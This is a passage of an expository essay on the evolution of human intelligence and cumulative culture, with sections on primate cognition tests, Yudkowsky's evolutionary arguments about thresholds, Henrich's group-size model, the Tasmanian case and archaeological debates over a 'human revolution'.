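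The pattern is less consistent across individual tasks. The children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, which required a judgement before acting. They tied on causality overall because of the fourth task, which gave each participant a single attempt to reach a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. Without that task, the children would have led on causality by 80% to 63%, and on the physical half by about 73% to 67%. On the social side, three trials of learning by demonstration produced nearly half the gap, which would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20 without them, still a large difference.

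Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on causality and suggested that what distinguishes humans may instead be a general understanding of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. They also acknowledged that humans had designed and run the tests. However, earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that apes do better with a partner of their own species, and the apes in this study approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did.

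Later studies make it less clear what the battery measures. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable with those of apes. *The lemur baseline* compared seven primate species, including mouse lemurs, which have tiny brains, and found no significant differences in the social half. Social skills may be much the same across other primates and rise sharply in humans. Or the tests may be too coarse to detect real differences, in which case the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is also weak evidence that their physical skills are similar.

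The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had far more experience of the physical world, so the children might learn faster even though the two groups tied on the physical tasks as a whole. But a toddler's brain is already more than twice as large as an adult chimpanzee's, and the children still did no better on those tasks.

### A new mechanism or more capacity

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that Darwin was wrong to call the mental difference between humans and the higher animals one of degree and not of kind. They accept that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but claim that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a person can see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, because the two animals have the same role even though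 they don't look alike. Penn and his colleagues think this ability underlies human language, causal reasoning and theory of mind.

In a standard test, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can pass. Penn and his colleagues reply that an animal might pass by comparing how varied each pair looks, without any idea of sameness. The objection is fair, but it makes their hypothesis hard to test, because most tasks an animal can do allow some simpler strategy.

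Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), argue that human and chimpanzee minds differ in degree rather than in kind. They object to "silver bullet" theories, which credit human intelligence to one special adaptation, because humans also do better at simple tasks that such adaptations don't explain. When rewarded for finding the odd object among three, chimpanzees needed about 2,200 trials to reach 90% accuracy, while children aged three to five needed about 200. In the card game of finding matching pairs, people can keep track of more than 12 cards, while chimpanzees struggle with even four. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that human brains can store more information and pass it between their parts faster, and attribute this to the increase in cortical neurons.

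A greater capacity could still produce a difference in kind. Someone who can hold only three items of a sequence in mind, such as A, B, A, can't discover that it is AB repeated, because the repetition only appears with the fourth item. Analogies also need at least four items. Cantlon and Piantadosi point to a similar result in computer science. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)) as the length *n* of its input increases, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. For example, it can check that some *a*'s come before some *b*'s, but not that there are equally many of each. This result applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it illustrates how a threshold could arise but doesn't identify one in the brain.

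Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe a bonobo and a girl who grew up with similar exposure to language and learned to use a keyboard of symbols. When researchers began testing them, at about age two, the girl's utterances averaged 1.91 meaningful units and the bonobo's 1.15. Nine months later the girl had reached 3.19 and the bonobo had not improved. He understood more than he could produce, including the difference between putting water in Coke and putting Coke in water, but he had trouble with requests to fetch two things at once. Either a limited memory or the lack of a specialised ability to combine words would explain this well, and evidence from one bonobo isn't enough to tell which it was.

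On present evidence, scale best explains the anatomy and the broad human advantage in learning and memory, while the results of Herrmann and colleagues favour social learning. The main evidence for a new mechanism is what apes have failed to do. More than one explanation may be right, because remembering a long demonstration makes it easier to copy. Laland and Seed, cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, suggest that each human ability exists in some other species and only the combination is unique. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further and attributes human brilliance to communities that share information over generations. Models of cultural accumulation make this idea precise.

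Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed on what separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. In 2013 he wrote that most of the differences were "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that they lay in how the brain processes information. He argued that the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. In 2025 he and Soares put size first: *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book, describes human brains as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". The two statements are compatible, since the later one concerns visible anatomy, and in 2013 he had already said that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. But the first suggests that AI could advance through better designs, and the second through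 larger models. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know which change took humans over the threshold, and that nobody can therefore tell how close AI systems are to a similar one.

### Whether evolution met diminishing returns

Whatever the difference consists of, Yudkowsky argues that each further gain was not harder for evolution to find than the last, or not sharply harder. He relies on the fossil dates and on the fact that brains grew even though they use a lot of energy.

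A mutation might let a brain do its usual work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking had little value, or extra neurons added little thinking, selection should keep the energy saving and leave a slightly smaller brain. Human ancestors' brains grew instead. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people sometimes respond to a more efficient way of using a resource by using so much more of it that they spend more on it overall. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in the brain's organisation made additional brain tissue more valuable.

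This inference assumes that energy did not become easier to get, but Herculano-Houzel thinks it did. According to UPI, she argues that early humans got more calories for less effort once they could slice and mash food with stone tools, and that cooking then made a much bigger brain possible. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. With energy easier to get, selection could have favoured more neurons even while each additional one was becoming less useful. Yudkowsky himself says the lack of recent brain growth may mean the returns have levelled off.

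His other argument again uses the mathematics of natural selection. A new mutation with an advantage *s* can easily disappear by bad luck while it is rare, and its chance of spreading through the whole population is only about 2*s*, or 6% for a 3% advantage. If it spreads through a population of *N* = 500,000, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, which is 2 × 13.12 ÷ 0.03, or about 875. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations.

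Many mutations can spread at the same time, but a mutation that is useful only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. About 68,000 generations passed between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. By these formulas, that is enough time for a chain of roughly 78 mutations, each dependent on the one before, if each gives a 3% advantage, but for only eight if each gives 0.3%. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that if the benefit of each new mutation had been falling steeply, human intelligence would hardly have evolved any further.

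One objection to the argument from fossil dates is that the intervals depend on which fossils one chooses. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself, using 3.2 million years for the earlier interval and 1.8 million for the later one. The two need not contain equal amounts of mental progress. He answers that throats, tools, campfires and brain sizes seem to have changed at a steady or slightly increasing rate. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and Tattersall and colleagues found that brains grew in irregular episodes.

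Selection for intelligence also probably became stronger. As human ancestors did more with their brains, their success depended more on how good those brains were. A million years of *Homo erectus* may therefore have included far more selection for intelligence than a million years of *Australopithecus*, and progress per unit of selection could have slowed while progress per year did not. Yudkowsky agrees that the pressure almost certainly rose, and concludes that steady returns would explain the apparent acceleration in brain growth well enough, so it is no evidence of increasing returns.

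Competition within the species is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's argument. The formulas describe reproductive success, which depends on how someone compares with rivals. If people prefer the cleverest-seeming mates and allies, being slightly cleverer than everyone else can lead to many more children, even if it barely helps with anything else. Successive mutations could then each give a 3% advantage while adding less and less ability. An AI system trying to solve a biology problem doesn't get this kind of advantage from being slightly better than the last one. Yudkowsky accepts that this could have happened to some extent, but says that only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would show diminishing returns.

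He adds that if returns had fallen off, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of all the others. Yet some of humanity's nearest relatives, including the Neanderthals, kept pace in brain size for a long time before they died out. Chimpanzees may have stayed behind because they faced different pressures. Evolution evidently met no insurmountable obstacle on the way to *Homo sapiens*. But nobody has measured how much ability each mutation added, and the argument is compatible with a moderate decline in returns.

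### Hard steps

The history of life on Earth may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is. Even if intelligence is extremely rare, every species able to ask the question will find that it evolved on its own planet. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), and Yudkowsky uses a simplified version of their conclusion. Their conclusion concerns "hard steps", which on average take much longer to occur than the time a planet has available.

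He imagines a crowd of people who each have five hours to pick five locks, which typically take ten or even a hundred hours each. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who open all five, the hundred-hour lock takes about as long on average as the ten-hour lock, because anyone who spent much longer on either ran out of time. They open the locks at times scattered across the five hours. Similarly, on a planet where intelligence evolved, the hard steps should be spread across its whole history, however difficult each one was.

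If there were five such steps in five billion years, the chance that a particular one followed the step before it within *x* billion years would be 1 − (1 − *x*/5)⁵. That is 0.6% for the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, and about 5% for fifty million years, Yudkowsky's figure for the time since human ancestors were about as intelligent as mice. The origins of complex cells and of multicellular life, which took about a billion years each, are much better candidates for such steps.

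The evolution of humans from apes therefore probably did not depend on rare luck. A hard step could still have come earlier, on the way to an ape like *Australopithecus*. Theorists also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and Yudkowsky notes that on some assumptions no correction is needed.

### How wide the human range is

Another argument for rapid progress compares people with one another. Yudkowsky says that people usually picture a scale of intelligence that runs from "village idiot" to "Einstein". He thinks these two would be close together on a scale that also included spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees. All human brains have nearly the same design, so an AI that reached the bottom of the human range might soon pass the top.

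Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, rejects this inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She compares people to a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car in the yard may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair because nearly all the design work is already done. An engineer who builds a first car from scratch and matches the slowest of them may still be far from the highest speeds, because the new car is already as fast as its design allows and improving it could take centuries.

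People may likewise be better or worse copies of one design. Harmful mutations keep appearing, and selection removes them only gradually. If a mutation arises in one gene copy in 100,000 and reduces its carriers' reproductive success by 1%, it settles at a frequency of about one in 1,000. With thousands of genes that affect the brain, everyone carries some such mutations, and some people carry more than others. This would produce a range of intelligence whether a better design was easy or almost impossible to find. Brain size is weak evidence that the range reflects a series of design improvements, because its correlation with measured IQ is only about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation.

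Grace's reply shows that similar brains are poor evidence for a narrow human range, but not that the range is wide. It also doesn't undermine the comparison with chimpanzees, because a healthy chimpanzee isn't a damaged human, and the distance between the most able chimpanzee and the most able human presumably does reflect changes in design. But as Grace points out in a reply to a commenter, if the human range is wide, getting from a chimpanzee to Einstein could still take a long time, even if chimpanzees are close to the least able people.

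## How accumulating culture can tip from stagnation into growth

People can live in the Arctic because they learn from one another a set of skills that no one could work out alone. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* that the !Kung San of the Kalahari desert can make arrow poison and find water, while the Inuit can live on tundra and ice, though both peoples have the same kind of brain. Each people inherits skills that earlier generations discovered. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skills that people pass on and improve over generations until they exceed what one person could invent.

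A group loses skills when learners copy them badly or an expert dies without a pupil, and gains them when people invent or improve them. Its culture accumulates only if the gains exceed the losses. A small change in how accurately people copy, how much they teach or how many of them learn from one another can therefore cause a phase change from stagnation to growth, without any jump in individual intelligence.

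### Gains and losses

Suppose a group keeps 90% of its skills from one generation to the next, and every hundred existing skills lead to five new ones. People also invent one skill per generation from scratch. Each existing skill then produces an average of 0.95 skills in the next generation, so the multiplication factor k is 0.95. The total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 skills, like the number of neutrons in a reactor that has not yet gone critical. If the group kept 94% of its skills, k would be 0.99 and the total would level off at 100. If it kept 96%, k would be 1.01 and the total would grow without limit.

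These numbers are invented, but they show how a steady improvement in copying can first raise a limit and then remove it. Growth just past the threshold is slow. With a k of 1.01, the number of skills eventually doubles about every 70 generations, or 1,750 years, so people living through such a phase change might not notice it.

Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated this process in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. They drew on earlier modelling by Magnus Enquist and colleagues, which found that a tradition's lifetime rises exponentially with copying accuracy. People have more chances to improve a tradition that lasts longer, and a group with many traditions has more to combine. The simulated group starts with two of ten basic skills and goes through 5,000 events. At each event, it acquires another basic skill, combines two skills, modifies one or loses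 one. Less useful skills are more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland found that small changes in copying accuracy could start cumulative culture. How often people modified and combined skills mattered less, and inventing entirely new ones seemed unimportant.

The tipping point is partly built into this set-up. Each event adds or removes one skill, so as long as there is something left to invent, the total tends to grow when fewer than half of the events are losses. If losses make up 40% of events, the group gains an average of 0.2 skills per event, and if they make up 60%, it loses 0.2. Lewis and Laland also ran a version in which the four rates varied independently, with broadly the same results. Neither version includes individuals who copy one another, and the rate of loss is used to represent how accurately they copy.

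Accuracy can improve without any change in genes. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes early improvements to abilities such as language and theory of mind, and later ones to simpler procedures, general principles and teaching. In many hunter-gatherer societies children learn by watching, sometimes while an adult slows the action down. Many pastoralists give more explicit instruction, and compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution. Culture can thus increase its own k, because people also pass on better ways to teach and learn.

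Learners can pick up a skill accurately without imitating every movement, and acquiring the skill is what matters for accumulation. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that precise copying is vulnerable when conditions vary, and that copying combined with trial and error may be more reliable.

### Henrich's model of group size

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, derived a threshold for the number of learners. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The model has four quantities:

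- *N* is the number of people who learn from one another.
- α is how far the most common result of copying falls below the original. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- β is how much the results vary between learners.
- ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577, which comes from the shape of the curve that Henrich uses for the results.

The curve is a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average is εβ above its peak. In a group of *N* people whose skills follow this curve, the best performer is on average β ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. To get from one generation's average to the next, therefore, go up by β ln *N* to reach the best performer, down by α for the usual loss in copying, and up by εβ because the average copy is slightly better than the most common one. This gives

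change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill improves when the right-hand side is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for *N* gives the critical population:

*N*\* = exp(α/β − ε)

For a skill with α/β = 7, the critical population is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. For a harder skill with α/β = 8, it is exp(7.423), or about 1,674. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the critical population by about 2.7. The table shows how much average skill changes per generation, in units of β.

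| People who learn from one another | α/β = 7 | α/β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

When the ratio is 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person they copy. A group of 100 usually has no such learner, so its best performance gets worse in most generations, while a group of 4,000 usually has several. The larger group has more chances of a lucky result, and everyone in it copies whoever gets one, though its members are no more intelligent.

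Better copying has the same effect. In a group of 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 declines by about 0.5 per generation. If better teaching reduced α by 7%, the skill would improve by about 0.05 per generation instead. Greater variation between learners also helps, because the next generation copies only the best result.

Henrich also considered learners who copy their parents some of the time. If they copy the best performer in a fraction *p* of cases, the change in skill is *p* times as large, so culture changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. A different bell curve gave a similar threshold.

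In the model, each skill has its own threshold, so a group of 800 could get better at a skill with an α/β ratio of 7 while getting worse at one with a ratio of 8. A skill may also become harder to learn as people improve it. α then rises until α/β equals ε + ln *N*, and improvement stops. Because logarithms grow slowly, a group ten times as large can only sustain a ratio about 2.3 higher. On these assumptions, a larger population leads to a higher plateau. For a takeoff to last, better skills would have to increase the population, for example by providing more food, or make copying more accurate. Henrich notes that technology and population affect each other, but his formula leaves this feedback out.

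### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People probably walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. People on the mainland just across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

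Archaeologists have found signs that the Tasmanians once had more technology. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. About 3,500 years ago, bone tools disappeared from the archaeological record. Tasmanians also seem to have lost the ability to make cold-weather clothing, perhaps because they had used bone tools to sew it. Their stone tools, however, became finer.

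Henrich assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else. He started from an estimate of 4,000 people at European contact, excluded children and most of the old, allowed for men and women having different crafts, and arrived at about 800 learners for any one skill. This is between the two critical populations of 616 and 1,674, so the model can produce the observed pattern, in which simple skills improve and difficult ones disappear. But Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real skill, so his calculation shows only that isolation could have had this effect. It also doesn't predict when the losses would occur, and bone tools lasted for more than 6,000 years after the sea cut Tasmania off.

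Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort. One argues that grease and ochre protect the skin from the weather better than clothes do, and another that hunting seals was a better use of time than fishing. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego at the tip of South America, which is also cold, windy and rich in seals. The Ona and Yahgan people there fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed skins into robes, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger populations to the north.

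The Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples. The Tiwi lived on two tropical islands and had little contact with the nearby Australian mainland. A cold climate can't explain their simple tools, and population size alone can't either, because there were about 5,500 Tiwi, more than the estimate for Tasmania.

The best-known example of cultural loss, the disappearance of fishing in Tasmania, is also the most doubtful. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but one researcher argues that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that if people living on that coast had never taken up fishing, it would be just as puzzling as if they had given it up.

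### Tests of the group-size effect

Laboratory experiments can vary group size directly. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes studies in which chains of participants pass on designs for paper aeroplanes, baskets and handaxes. Designs are more likely to improve over successive generations of participants when participants can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. Participants don't need to understand why a design works, as long as they copy the successful ones.

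In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested Henrich's idea with a computer game. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 saw how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, which was harder to make, and could then learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups were more likely to preserve both skills and more often improved on what they had learned.

Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, report the objection that many such experiments confuse faster learning with greater ability. If a group solves a puzzle in an hour and a person working alone doesn't, that person might still have solved it in three hours. Cumulative culture requires the group to produce something that no individual could have produced alone. The experiments are good evidence that having more people to learn from can help, but they can't confirm a threshold of several hundred people or show what happens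 over centuries.

Evidence from real populations is more disputed. Nichols and colleagues mention several critics of Henrich's account of Tasmania. One of them, the philosopher Krist Vaesen, argued with three archaeologists in 2016 that models of this kind link population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts them. For example, children in small societies often learn crafts from their parents, whereas learners in Henrich's model seek out the best performer in the whole population. Henrich had cited studies in which parents accounted for 70 to 80% of craft learning, though other studies put their influence at about 5%. His formula allows for learning from parents, but only if the remaining learning comes from the best performer. Vaesen and his colleagues also cited comparisons of hunter-gatherer peoples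 that had found no relation between population size and tool complexity.

Henrich and other modellers replied that the model depends on how many people learn from one another, which a census does not measure, because a small band may be part of a very large network. They considered islands a better test because islands have clear boundaries. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But the relation is loose. The Trobriand Islands, with some 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, while Tikopia, with 1,500, had 22. The reply did not persuade Vaesen and his colleagues. The number of connected learners probably affects what a culture can sustain, but it is one influence among several, and nobody has shown that a real society crossed a threshold of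 the size the formula gives.

### Why the first steps rarely pay

If cumulative culture is so useful, it is surprising that so few species have it. Boyd and Richerson begin their explanation by distinguishing two kinds of social learning. In the first, a young monkey that follows its mother to a fruit tree may learn by itself to eat the fruit. Because it starts from scratch, it wouldn't inherit a better way of opening the fruit if she had found one. In the second, an animal learns by observing another, so it can start from what the other animal does and add to it.

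Boyd and Richerson then ask when natural selection would favour an ability to learn by observation if that ability has some drawback, such as needing extra brain tissue. In one of their models, each animal watches a random member of the previous generation and copies a skill if that animal has it. Suppose an animal has a 5% chance of discovering the skill alone, learning it takes the same effort either way, and the environment has a 1% chance each generation of changing and making the old skill useless.

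When observers are rare, only 5% of the animals they watch have a skill to copy. The benefit of observation is then 4.7% of the skill's value, which is the chance that the watched animal has the skill (0.05), times the chance that the skill is still useful (0.99), times the chance that the observer wouldn't have discovered it anyway (0.95). Once observation is common, the skill spreads through the population over many generations, and the benefit rises to 79%. An ability to observe whose drawbacks equalled 10% of the skill's value would therefore persist where it was already common, but wouldn't spread where it was rare.

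Boyd and Richerson call this gap an "adaptive valley". Their second model, in which skills can improve beyond what an individual could learn in a lifetime, has the same valley because the first observers can copy only what others learned alone. They suggest that a species might cross it by accident. An ability to understand what others want could evolve because it helps predict their behaviour, and later turn out to help with copying. Cleverness alone doesn't seem to be enough. Capuchin monkeys use tools and live in groups, but Boyd and Richerson report good laboratory evidence that the monkeys don't learn by observation.

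If there is a valley, many species may have been intelligent enough to benefit from cumulative culture without ever acquiring it. A species that crossed the valley could then move far ahead of its relatives, as humans have moved ahead of chimpanzees, even if it had started with only slightly better brains.

### How brains and culture may have driven each other

Henrich's model assumes that people's abilities stay the same, which is reasonable over a few thousand years but not over two million. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models brains and culture evolving together. The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals. A larger brain in itself makes an individual more likely to die, but it can hold more knowledge, which helps the individual survive and lets the group support more members. Individuals can learn alone or from others, and natural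 selection acts on how much they do of each.

Under some conditions this produces a feedback loop. Larger groups contain more knowledge, which makes learning from others more valuable. Selection then favours bigger brains to store that knowledge and a longer youth to acquire it, and the extra knowledge supports still larger groups. Muthukrishna and colleagues classify a simulated species as having cumulative culture if a member learning alone would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge.

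Most simulated species never evolve cumulative culture. If everyone starts out learning from others, it evolves under a wide range of conditions once copying is more than about 85% accurate, but if everyone starts out learning alone, copying has to be almost perfect. This simulation therefore has an adaptive valley too. The valley is easier to cross when ancestors are good at learning alone, because they then know things worth copying, but if they are too good at it, there is little reason to copy them. Crossing is also easier when knowledge greatly improves survival and when reproductive success is fairly evenly shared. Fierce competition to reproduce favours big-brained individuals that learn alone, and populations of them often die out.

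Muthukrishna and colleagues compare the simulated species with real ones. Among primates, the correlation between brain size and group size is between 0.48 and 0.61. The simulation gives 0.42 for species that learn mostly alone and 0.72 for those that learn mostly from others, which is a reasonable match. The match is worse for brain size and the length of youth, where the correlation is 0.17 among simulated species that learn mostly from others and 0.61 among real primates, though the two measures of youth differ slightly. These results give the model modest support, since other theories of brain evolution also predict that brain size rises with group size.

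Yudkowsky infers that additional brain tissue became more valuable because brains were better organised. If the feedback was real, additional tissue could also have become more valuable because there was more to learn from other people. Brains could then have kept growing even if each addition did less and less to help an individual solve new problems alone.

### Whether other animals have cumulative culture

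Many animals have traditions. Lewis and Laland cite a list of 39 that are common in some chimpanzee populations and absent from others, with no obvious ecological reason. To count as cumulative, however, a tradition has to be too complex for an individual to invent, and complexity alone doesn't show that it is. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of some animals that have no cultural learning at all. When Lewis and Laland wrote in 2012, the best candidates for cumulative culture in other animals were the hammers and anvils of chimpanzees and the stepped leaf tools of New Caledonian crows, and it was hard to rule out that a single clever animal could have invented either.

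When experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in a pair of homing pigeons with a naive one, the pair's route home became more direct over successive replacements. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* shows in simulation that this improvement can arise without sophisticated communication or thought. The improvement has a limit, though, because no route is shorter than a straight line.

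Two experiments published in 2024 tested individual invention more directly. Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing aside one tab and then another, with a reward after the second step. Bees that had the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers trained some bees by adding a temporary reward after the first step, and five of the 15 untrained bees that accompanied them learned the whole sequence. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed peanuts if they put a ball into a drawer and closed the drawer. No chimpanzee managed this in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each of the two groups, 14 others learned to do it.

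Both species can therefore learn from others something that none of the animals tested discovered alone, which is one component of cumulative culture. But in both cases people supplied the invention, and no later animal improved on it, so the experiments don't show the repeated improvement that makes culture cumulative.

In a paper also published in 2024, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman propose that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. They accept that other animals can accumulate changes over generations. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes a piece of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the ants' crop has become different from wild fungi. But such systems eventually stop accumulating changes, whereas humans have so far kept finding new things to build on.

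The arithmetic of gains and losses provides one explanation for the difference, since a culture with a k of 0.95 or 0.99 accumulates skills for a while and then stops. Morgan and Feldman suggest another, which is that animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. This would limit what their cultures could contain, however well they copied, and it would fit Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence that chimpanzees can keep track of fewer things at once than people can. If Morgan and Feldman are right, human ancestors would have needed a greater capacity to hold a plan in mind as well as better copying and larger groups, though that capacity could still have grown gradually.

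## Whether the archaeological record shows a rapid change

Models of cultural accumulation show that a small change could have tipped human culture from stagnation into growth, but they don't show that this happened. If it did, archaeologists should find a long period in which people made much the same things, followed by one in which they kept adding to what they knew. Proposed dates for the change range from about two million to about 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists also disagree about whether it began with a new gene or a larger population, and some doubt that there was a single change.

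### The case for a human revolution

People with skeletons much like those of people today lived in Africa long before figurines and cave paintings became common. This is puzzling, Project Syndicate's *Did Humans Invent Modernity* explains, because if the biological changes that produced *Homo sapiens* had also brought language and symbolic thought, African sites between 200,000 and 100,000 years old should contain ornaments, complex tools and graves with offerings. For most of the twentieth century, archaeologists knew of very few such finds there. In Europe, they appear together from about 45,000 years ago.

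Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, attributed the delay to a late change in the brain, which Klein (1995) placed in Africa between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter*, he speculates that a lucky mutation reorganised the brain without enlarging it, and that this may have made modern spoken language possible. Language would have let people think through complicated situations as well as talk about them.

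Klein relied partly on how consistent the later evidence is. In a 2000 paper, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he says that only remains less than 40,000 years old routinely imply the inventiveness and social life of foragers known from history. He also used animal bones from the South African coast. Earlier people there hunted many eland, a fairly placid antelope, and caught few fish, while later people fished heavily and killed more buffalo and wild pigs. Around the same time, people spread from Africa across Eurasia and replaced the Neanderthals.

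The idea's weakness is that fossil skulls, as Klein acknowledged, show a brain's size but almost nothing about its organisation. In 2002, researchers in Germany compared the human form of FOXP2, a gene that affects speech, with the chimpanzee and mouse forms, and Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* presented their result as support for Klein. But Neanderthals had the same variant, as American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* points out, so it is probably much older than 50,000 years. Even a variant that arose about 50,000 years ago wouldn't settle the matter, because it could have been a consequence of cultural innovation rather than a cause, a possibility raised in *Culture, genes, and the human revolution*. Genes for digesting milk spread after people began keeping dairy animals, and a gene for fluent speech might have spread among people who already had a language.

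### Modern behaviour before 50,000 years ago

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of modern behaviour in Europe for its origin. They reviewed the African Middle Stone Age, which began between 300,000 and 250,000 years ago, and found blades, bone tools and pigments, along with evidence of fishing and long-distance exchange, at sites far apart in place and time. In their view, Africans developed these tools and practices gradually and then carried them to other continents, where the change looks sudden because nearly all of them arrived together.

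Klein already knew of some early African evidence, such as barbed bone points about 90,000 years old found in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He responded in 2000 that claims for art before 50,000 years ago should rest on fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. The demand was reasonable because a few scratches on a bone can be accidental.

Later finds largely meet it. Archaeologists have found engraved ochre and dozens of pierced shells about 75,000 years old at Blombos Cave in South Africa. Pierced shells from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are at least 142,000 years old. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, about 300,000 years ago, people used pigments and brought in obsidian, a volcanic glass, from tens of kilometres away.

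These finds are evidence against a revolution 50,000 years ago, but they don't show steady progress either. *The revolution that still isn't* (Scerri and Will, 2023) reviews Africa region by region and finds no date when the innovations all appear together and no gradual build-up across the continent. Innovations appear in one region, last for a while and often disappear. In southern Africa, for example, people made finely worked stone points about 75,000 years ago and small blunt-backed blades about 65,000 years ago, and later stopped making both. The Natural History Museum's *The way we think about the first modern humans in Africa* describes heavy axes and picks in Central Africa and stemmed tools in the north, and suggests that deserts and rivers kept populations apart for long periods.

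Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that population size and contact between groups strongly influenced what they made. On their account, the scattered population took many millennia to become large and connected enough for innovations to keep accumulating.

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas had modelled a similar idea in 2009. They extended Henrich's model of group size to many groups that exchange migrants. In their model, skills build up where groups are dense enough or in close enough contact, and decline elsewhere. They used the DNA of living people to estimate past populations, and calculated that Europe about 45,000 years ago was as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa about 90,000 years ago, when modern behaviour first appeared there. If so, the same density threshold could explain when modern behaviour appeared in both regions,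 without any change in the brain.

Shell sizes are direct evidence against part of this. Heavy collecting leaves shellfish less time to grow, so small shells in old rubbish heaps suggest many collectors. Klein and Teresa Steele reported in 2013 that South African shells from the Middle Stone Age were consistently larger than later ones. They inferred that the population had stayed small while people were making the early beads and engravings, and had grown sharply only around 50,000 years ago. The model's result also depends on how it defines complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines it by how much the parts of a technique depend on one another, and finds that population then matters much less. Density may help to explain why innovations lasted in some places, but it hasn't been shown to explain their timing.

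### Counting the steps in a stone tool

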